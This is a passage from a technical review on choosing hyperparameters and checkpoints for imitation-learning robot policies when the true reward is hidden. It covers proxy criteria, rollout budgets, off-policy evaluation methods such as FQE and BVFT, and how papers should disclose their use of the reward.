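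Hussenot and colleagues write that settings transfer better within a suite. That holds in three rows of the table, but in the other three, settings from the other suite did slightly better. They also write that cloning's settings transferred very well from Adroit to Gym and poorly from Gym to Adroit, but their numbers show the reverse, with 0.37 from Adroit to Gym and 0.85 from Gym to Adroit. A mislabelled axis probably doesn't explain this, because the printed labels fit their statement that relocate and Humanoid were the worst targets. The pattern they describe does hold for the adversarial method and PWIL.

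The difficulty of a target depended on the algorithm as well as the task. The adversarial method averaged 0.17 on Humanoid and 0.16 on relocate with settings chosen on other tasks, but could reach 1.10 and 0.58 with settings chosen on those two. Cloning did worst on HalfCheetah, at 0.29, although HalfCheetah was the easiest target for the adversarial method.

Some source tasks were much better than others. Within Adroit, relocate was the best source in seven of the nine cases where door, hammer or pen was the target. Tuning on the hardest related task would not have worked as well in Gym, where Humanoid was the best source in only one of 12 cases. Hopper was the worst source for the adversarial method. The settings that scored 1.19 on Hopper scored 0.12 on Ant and no more than 0.17 on any Adroit task. Reusing settings tuned only on Hopper, a popular benchmark, is therefore a considerable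 risk.

These figures slightly overstate how well transfer works, because state divergence still chose the checkpoint, which requires rollouts on the target task. When the final policy was used instead, PWIL's average after transfer within a suite fell from 0.79 to 0.64 on Gym and from 0.50 to 0.36 on Adroit. Copying the best stopping time from the source tasks almost always did worse than not stopping early.

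Transfer may be poor because tasks need different settings, or because the same settings give different results from one training run to the next. The first column of the table probably scores the same run that won the selection, while transfer always requires a new run. Suppose the scores of 25 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the variance comes from the random seed. The best run is then expected to score 0.39 above the average, but a new run with its configuration is expected to score only 0.20 above it, even on the same task. Retraining each winning configuration on its own task with a new seed would separate the two causes. Until then, the drop from the first column to the second is an upper estimate of how much the tasks differ.

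Even with these losses, transferring hyperparameters has the practical advantage of avoiding a new search for each task. The average loss was about 0.2 for cloning on Adroit, but the adversarial method would have failed almost completely on Humanoid with transferred settings.

### One pool of runs and nine tasks

The 100 practitioners aren't independent replications. The 20 practitioners for each seed draw from the same pool of 100 runs, and the best run in the pool appears in about five of their draws. About three-quarters of draws contain at least one of the five best runs, so many of the results depend on a handful of agents. The spread across practitioners measures the luck of drawing 25 configurations from these pools, but not how much the ranking of criteria would change with new tasks. There are only nine data points, in two families, for answering that question.

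The practitioners also keep the policy they selected, so the study tests whether a criterion can find a good policy among those already trained. It provides less evidence about whether the same configuration would produce a good policy if trained again.

The tasks also favoured state divergence because the simulator reported the robot's full state as a short list of numbers, which makes distances between states easy to compute. Hussenot and colleagues suggest learned embeddings for camera images, and name partial observability and imperfect demonstrations as open problems. In Hussenot's thesis, PWIL learned to open a door from videos of 25 human demonstrations, using distances in an embedding trained on the same videos, and succeeded consistently. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single training recipe, so it doesn't show that the distance could choose among several.

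### Would the ranking hold for human demonstrations?

All the demonstrations in the comparison came from trained agents. On Gym, the expert and two of the three learners used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, so the learners were probably well able to copy the expert's behaviour. Orsini and colleagues found that demonstrations from trained agents are a poor substitute for human ones. With human data on the door and hammer tasks, discriminators needed stronger regularisation, smaller networks and lower learning rates, as well as the different reward formula described earlier.

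The differences that Orsini and colleagues describe would directly affect state divergence, though they did not test selection criteria. People pause to think, which adds many nearly identical idle states to the data. Some hammer demonstrations have such low returns that Orsini and colleagues suspect those attempts failed. People also decided when a task was finished, while the policy always had to run for exactly 200 steps, so matching the human distribution of states may be impossible.

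Suppose a person opens the door in 100 steps and ends the recording. One policy copies the movement exactly and then holds the door open for the remaining 100 steps. It spends half of the episode in a position that makes up about 1% of the demonstration. A second policy opens the door at half speed and passes through every position in almost the same proportions as the person. State divergence computed from positions alone would be lower for the second policy, so that policy would be selected. The first policy would earn a higher true reward because it holds the door open for longer. Including velocities in the state would also penalise the slow policy, but it wouldn't remove the penalty for holding the door open.

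Two tasks can't settle the question, but they give a good reason to doubt that a ranking of criteria based only on synthetic demonstrations will carry over unchanged.

### Later evidence

A brief literature search up to 2026 found no replication of the comparison and no later study as broad. The closest is the RACE paper by Kim and colleagues, which cites the 2021 study but leaves out state divergence, imitation return and the choice of configuration. The two studies agree on action error. In 80 simulated training runs, the checkpoint with the lowest squared error on held-out demonstrations was never the best of the 12, although random choice would have picked the best one in about seven runs.

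The later evidence on state divergence is less favourable. In Chiang and colleagues' tests, PWIL checkpoints chosen by Wasserstein distance lost 25% of the best return on average, compared with about 2% for PWIL on Gym in the 2021 data. Chiang and colleagues used one demonstration instead of 11, which gives a much poorer picture of the states an expert visits. The 2021 figure also comes from configurations already chosen using the true return, so many of their checkpoints were probably good. Both differences could explain part of the gap. An experiment that varied only the number of demonstrations would show how quickly state divergence loses its advantage as demonstrations become fewer.

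## How should tuning be done and reported when the reward is hidden?

All the proxy criteria are sometimes wrong, and scored rollouts can catch some of the errors. Someone tuning a robot policy can often watch a few dozen episodes and count the successes, even if scoring every candidate would take too long. Using these counts relaxes the assumption that the reward is hidden, but they may still be the best basis for a final choice.

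### How far a few scored rollouts go

Suppose one policy succeeds 70% of the time and another 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2)/0.1² ≈ 290

rollouts, where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. Testing 25 configurations this way takes about 7,250 rollouts, or 60 hours of robot time at 30 seconds each. Testing a shortlist of three takes 870 rollouts and about seven hours. The real-robot tests of RACE by Kim and colleagues took 1,800 rollouts at 30 per checkpoint, which is enough to detect differences of about 30 percentage points with the same reliability.

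Choosing a policy takes less evidence than proving that it is better. With 30 rollouts each, the policy with an 80% success rate would beat the one with a 70% rate about 81% of the time, if a coin flip settles ties. Dividing a limited number of rollouts among many candidates is harder. Suppose 25 policies have true success rates averaging 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a proxy has a correlation of 0.6 with the true rate. Choosing by the proxy alone gives an expected success rate of about 82%, compared with 90% for choosing with perfect knowledge. The table shows approximate results, under the normal model used earlier, for using the proxy to pick a shortlist and rollouts to choose from it.

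| Policies tested | Expected success, 150 rollouts in total | Expected success, 870 rollouts in total |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 by proxy | 85% | 86% |
| Top 5 by proxy | 85% | 87% |
| All 25 | 79% | 86% |

With 150 rollouts, testing all 25 policies six times each leads to a worse choice than using the proxy alone. With 870 rollouts, it hardly matters how many policies make the proxy's shortlist. Shortlisting by proxy is therefore most useful when rollouts are scarce, as they usually are on real robots.

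If the proxy leaves a good policy off the shortlist, that policy can't be selected. In Kim and colleagues' simulations with held-out demonstrations, RACE's top three included the best of 12 checkpoints in 75% of runs, compared with 59% for validation loss and 25% for a random three. Critical Interval MSE could also be used to produce a shortlist, but neither metric has been shown to shortlist well across very different configurations.

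The final score for the selected hyperparameter configuration should come from new rollouts, because the rollouts used to select it tend to overstate its success rate. This requires only one more set of rollouts.

### Stopping early and testing elsewhere

A sequential test saves rollouts by stopping once the evidence is strong enough. For example, one could run two policies in paired episodes, ignore pairs in which both succeed or both fail, and stop when one policy has six more wins than the other. With success rates of 70% and 80% and independent outcomes, this takes about 55 episodes per policy on average and picks the better one 96% of the time. A fixed-length test would need about 117 to be as reliable. If both policies succeed 75% of the time, the sequential test takes about 96 episodes per policy on average, but then either choice is fine. The stopping rule has to be fixed in advance,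 because repeating an ordinary significance test after every few rollouts and stopping at the first positive result would produce too many false positives.

Some or all of the real rollouts can be replaced with a calibrated simulator, whose physics and images engineers have adjusted to match the real setup, or a learned world model, a network that predicts what the robot would observe after each action. Kim and colleagues point out that either is useful only to the extent that it matches the real task, and that building one can take extra data and computation. They did not compare RACE with these evaluators, so their study doesn't show whether either would choose checkpoints better than RACE does.

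A simulator that overstates every policy's success rate equally still ranks them correctly, but it can misrank them if its errors differ between policies. For example, a simulator that makes objects too easy to grip favours a policy with a careless grasp. Both simulators and world models still require a success signal, because someone has to define success in the simulator or judge the world model's predicted outcomes.

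Hybrid methods run the same policy in matched real and simulated episodes, then use many more simulated episodes to correct for chance variation in the real ones. If simulated episodes are practically unlimited, the number of real rollouts needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between matched real and simulated outcomes. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce 290 rollouts to about 55, but a correlation of 0.3 would reduce them only to 264. Because hybrid methods include real episodes, their estimates stay unbiased even when the simulator is poor, unlike estimates from simulation alone.

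### Estimating return from a log

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from recorded data without running the policy. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) does this by learning Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It starts with Q = 0 and repeatedly trains a network to predict

r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))

for every logged step, where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state, and Q on the right is the network from the previous round. The policy's estimated return is the average of Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the logged starting states.

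FQE can combine parts of different episodes. Suppose one logged episode goes from A to B and then fails, and another goes from C to B and then reaches the goal for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, FQE estimates a value of 0.99 from A for a policy that goes from A to B to the goal, although no logged episode took that route.

Paine and colleagues tested FQE on ten simulated tasks with 256 policies each. A quarter of the policies came from behavioural cloning, half from CRR, which copies the logged actions but favours those with high estimated value, and a quarter from D4PG, which is not constrained to stay close to the logged actions. On most tasks, the rank correlation between FQE's estimates and true return was above 0.9 among the cloning policies and among the CRR policies. It was much lower for D4PG on the two humanoid tasks. In extreme cases, D4PG overestimated the value of its own policies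 so much that it looked like the best algorithm when it was the worst. FQE reduced this overestimation but did not eliminate it.

The high correlations for cloning are encouraging for imitation learning, but FQE needs reward labels, which demonstrations lack, and adding them afterwards wouldn't be enough. If every logged episode ends in success with a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, Q = 1 everywhere fits every step perfectly, whichever policy is being evaluated. FQE could then give every candidate the same perfect score. It also needs labelled failures, or at least data from policies that sometimes fail.

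### The evaluator needs tuning too

FQE trains a network, so it has its own network size, learning rate and training length to set. Paine and colleagues used default values and checked only the training length, which made little difference on the simpler tasks. They left the rest as an open problem. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Jiang, 2021) calls this a chicken-and-egg situation, because tuning the policy first requires tuning the evaluator.

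The BVFT method checks, without training another network, whether each candidate's value function agrees with its targets, which combine the rewards and later values in the log. Single steps are too noisy for this check. For example, if an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the correct value of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 every time. BVFT therefore compares two value functions at a time, groups steps so that each function is nearly constant within a group, and averages the targets in each group. A candidate's score is its largest error over all these comparisons. The only remaining setting is how finely to group the values, which BVFT chooses by minimising the same error.

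On tasks with discrete actions, such as Atari games, BVFT sometimes needed a twentieth as much data as FQE. It was weaker with continuous actions, which most robots have, because the value functions produced during training were often poor. For those tasks, Zhang and Jiang ran FQE with several settings and used a variant of BVFT to choose among the results. Cloned policies would also need this approach, since cloning doesn't produce a value function.

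*Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (Miyaguchi, 2022) derives four ways to choose FQE's settings, two of which have no hyperparameters of their own. One term in the error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving that term takes 16 times as much data. The bound also grows with the mismatch between the logged data and the policy, and it can't fall below a limit set by the best candidate FQE configuration.

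### When can offline selection work?

*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) proves that selecting the best policy is, in the worst case, no easier than evaluating a policy, even though selection doesn't require exact returns. The proof turns any reliable selector into an evaluator. It adds a new starting state with two options: collect a known reward x and stop, or run the policy under evaluation. If the selector picks the policy, the policy's return is above x, up to some tolerance. Repeating this with different values of x narrows down the return.

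In the worst case, selection therefore needs as much data as evaluation, an amount that grows as A^(H−1) for A actions and H steps. With two actions and 21 steps, that factor is about a million. Real problems usually need less data, but the result means that no selection method can be efficient on all of them. FQE can avoid the worst case if the log covers all the states and actions that any candidate policy would reach and the network can represent their values. Demonstrations rarely provide that coverage, because a flawed policy reaches states that the expert didn't visit.

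Liu and colleagues also propose IBES, which scores value functions by how far they are from satisfying the equation for optimal values. Its network predicts fixed targets, so its settings can be chosen by ordinary validation. However, IBES needs a log that covers an optimal policy as well as the candidates, and at least one candidate value function must be nearly optimal. On two classic control tasks, using FQE to pick ten policies and IBES to choose one of them worked more consistently than either method alone. On two Atari games with standard logged data, neither FQE nor IBES consistently beat choosing at random.

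*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also combines two methods, but mainly to save computation. It first ranks policies by weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to logged episodes that the candidate would have been likely to produce. This needs only one model of the logged behaviour for all the candidates, whereas FQE needs a new network for each. However, if a deterministic policy differs from the log on a single step, that episode gets zero weight, so practitioners usually give the policy a small probability of taking other actions, often 1%, which is another setting to choose.

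### An imitation method tuned without new rollouts

*A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* (Smith, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) applied offline selection to imitation. Its algorithm learns from a small set of expert data and a larger set recorded by a mediocre policy. It rewards each step by its closeness to the nearest expert step, then trains a policy by offline reinforcement learning.

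1. Set aside part of the data for evaluation.
2. Take at least two policies of known quality, and tune the evaluator (Expected SARSA, a relative of FQE) until its estimates settle near their known values and tell them apart.
3. Train policies with different settings and random seeds, and estimate each one's return with the tuned evaluator.
4. Run the policy with the highest estimate in the real environment and report its score.

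No candidate interacted with the environment before the final test, which removes the most direct form of leakage. However, the evaluator used true rewards for the recorded steps, and knowing the quality of two policies also gives information about the reward. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this. They also write that, to their knowledge, no earlier imitation work had fully treated the reward as unknown, though Hussenot and colleagues had selected policies by reward-free criteria two years earlier.

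On four simulated robots, the selected policies scored 75 on average, compared with 64 for the mediocre policy and 31 for behavioural cloning. The study doesn't report what oracle selection would have achieved, so we can't tell from these results how much was lost in selection.

Replacing the true rewards with learned ones would make the procedure reward-free. Smith and colleagues had a constructed reward but used it only for training, and the other offline selection studies discussed here also used true rewards. With learned rewards, FQE would estimate imitation return, so it would have that criterion's weaknesses as well as its own errors. A reward based on distance to the expert's steps might still do better than a changing discriminator, because it stays the same for every candidate.

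### What should a paper disclose?

A paper can show how it used the reward by listing every decision that depended on it. The list should cover the choice of configuration, checkpoint, random seed and algorithm variant, as well as the settings of any proxy and any inherited defaults. For example, Liu and colleagues note that the original experiments with CQL, an offline method, built on online algorithms that others had already tuned for the same environments. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every weight of the network counts as a hyperparameter, so "tuning" would mean training on the true environment. A disclosure list takes a paragraph. It doesn't remove any leakage, but it lets readers judge which results they could reproduce without the reward.

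Human ratings of success should be reported too. A researcher who watches 150 rollouts and keeps the policy with the most successes has used 150 reward labels, even if no reward function appears in the code. Informal viewing also counts, such as dropping a configuration because its videos look bad. It helps to report the number of rated episodes, how success was defined, and whether the rater knew which policy was running. Hiding the policy's identity guards against rater bias and takes little more than some organisation.

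Reporting the proxy-selected score beside the oracle-selected score shows how much a method's performance depends on tuning with the hidden reward. Hussenot and colleagues did this in their 2021 comparison. On a benchmark, the policies and their true returns already exist, so the extra work is computing the proxy, which may include some rollouts. The proxy-selected score estimates what a practitioner would get. A large gap between the two scores may be due to the proxy rather than the method, so results for two proxies are more informative than results for one.

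Another practice is to choose settings on one group of tasks and test them on others. Paine and colleagues credit this protocol to RL Unplugged and D4RL, two offline reinforcement learning benchmarks from 2020. It keeps the test task's reward out of tuning, provided nobody revises the settings after seeing the test results. In the 2021 data, however, transferred settings usually scored lower than settings chosen on the target task. The protocol also requires enough tasks to split, and it favors methods whose settings transfer well over methods that are excellent once tuned.

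### Equal budgets and tuning curves

Researchers often tune their own method harder than the baselines. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, tried to avoid this by giving each of 15 methods the same budget of 50 random configurations on each of nine small tasks, for a total of 6,750 trained models. Equal budgets remove the advantage of a longer search but not reward leakage, because they still chose each method's configuration by validation reward. Their method, ADVISOR, trains partly on reward, so anyone who uses it has a reward to tune on. The pure imitation baselines train without reward, so using reward to choose their configurations makes their scores oracle-tuned.

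A single budget can still mislead. As *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) explains, a small model may win when researchers try few configurations and a larger one when they try many. *Show Your Work* (2019), by Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, therefore proposes plotting the expected best score against the number of configurations tried. Given B random configurations with scores v₁ ≤ … ≤ v_B, one way to estimate the expected best of n is

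Σ vᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(B, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of n in which vᵢ is the best score. For scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the expected best of two is 0.80. Drawing with replacement instead gives 0.76, because it sometimes picks the same configuration twice.

The estimate with replacement is biased downwards, but an unbiased estimate isn't necessarily better for comparing methods. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared how often three estimators led to the wrong conclusion about which of two models was better. The two biased estimators led to fewer wrong conclusions than the unbiased one, which Dodge and colleagues take as a hint that low variance and low overall error matter too.

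These curves show performance under oracle selection, but imitation researchers could add a curve for selection by proxy. They would sort the configurations by proxy score and put their true scores into the same formula. The table shows the results for the five policies and two proxies from the first section, where both proxies had a rank correlation of 0.6 with the true return.

| Configurations tried | Oracle selection | Proxy A | Proxy B |
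|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

With proxy A, trying more than two configurations makes the expected result worse, because a larger search is more likely to include the mediocre policy that the proxy overrates. A practitioner using proxy A should therefore try no more than two. The oracle curve can't show this, because it never falls as the search grows.

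Drawing these curves requires no training beyond the random sweep itself. They describe only the range of settings in that sweep and don't apply to settings found by hand or by an adaptive search, since those aren't independent random draws. The right end of a curve is the least certain part because it depends on a few of the best configurations.

The average and spread of a method's scores across the same sweep show how sensitive it is to its settings, and so how much it gains from oracle selection. For large models, the main obstacle is the compute the sweep requires. Weihs and colleagues limited their sensitivity study to the nine small tasks because training a single model for their realistic navigation tasks could take a GPU-week. Training 50 configurations of each of 15 methods would have taken about 14 GPU-years per task. A smaller sweep of the new method and its closest rival would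 take far less compute and still show whether the new method's advantage depends on careful tuning.
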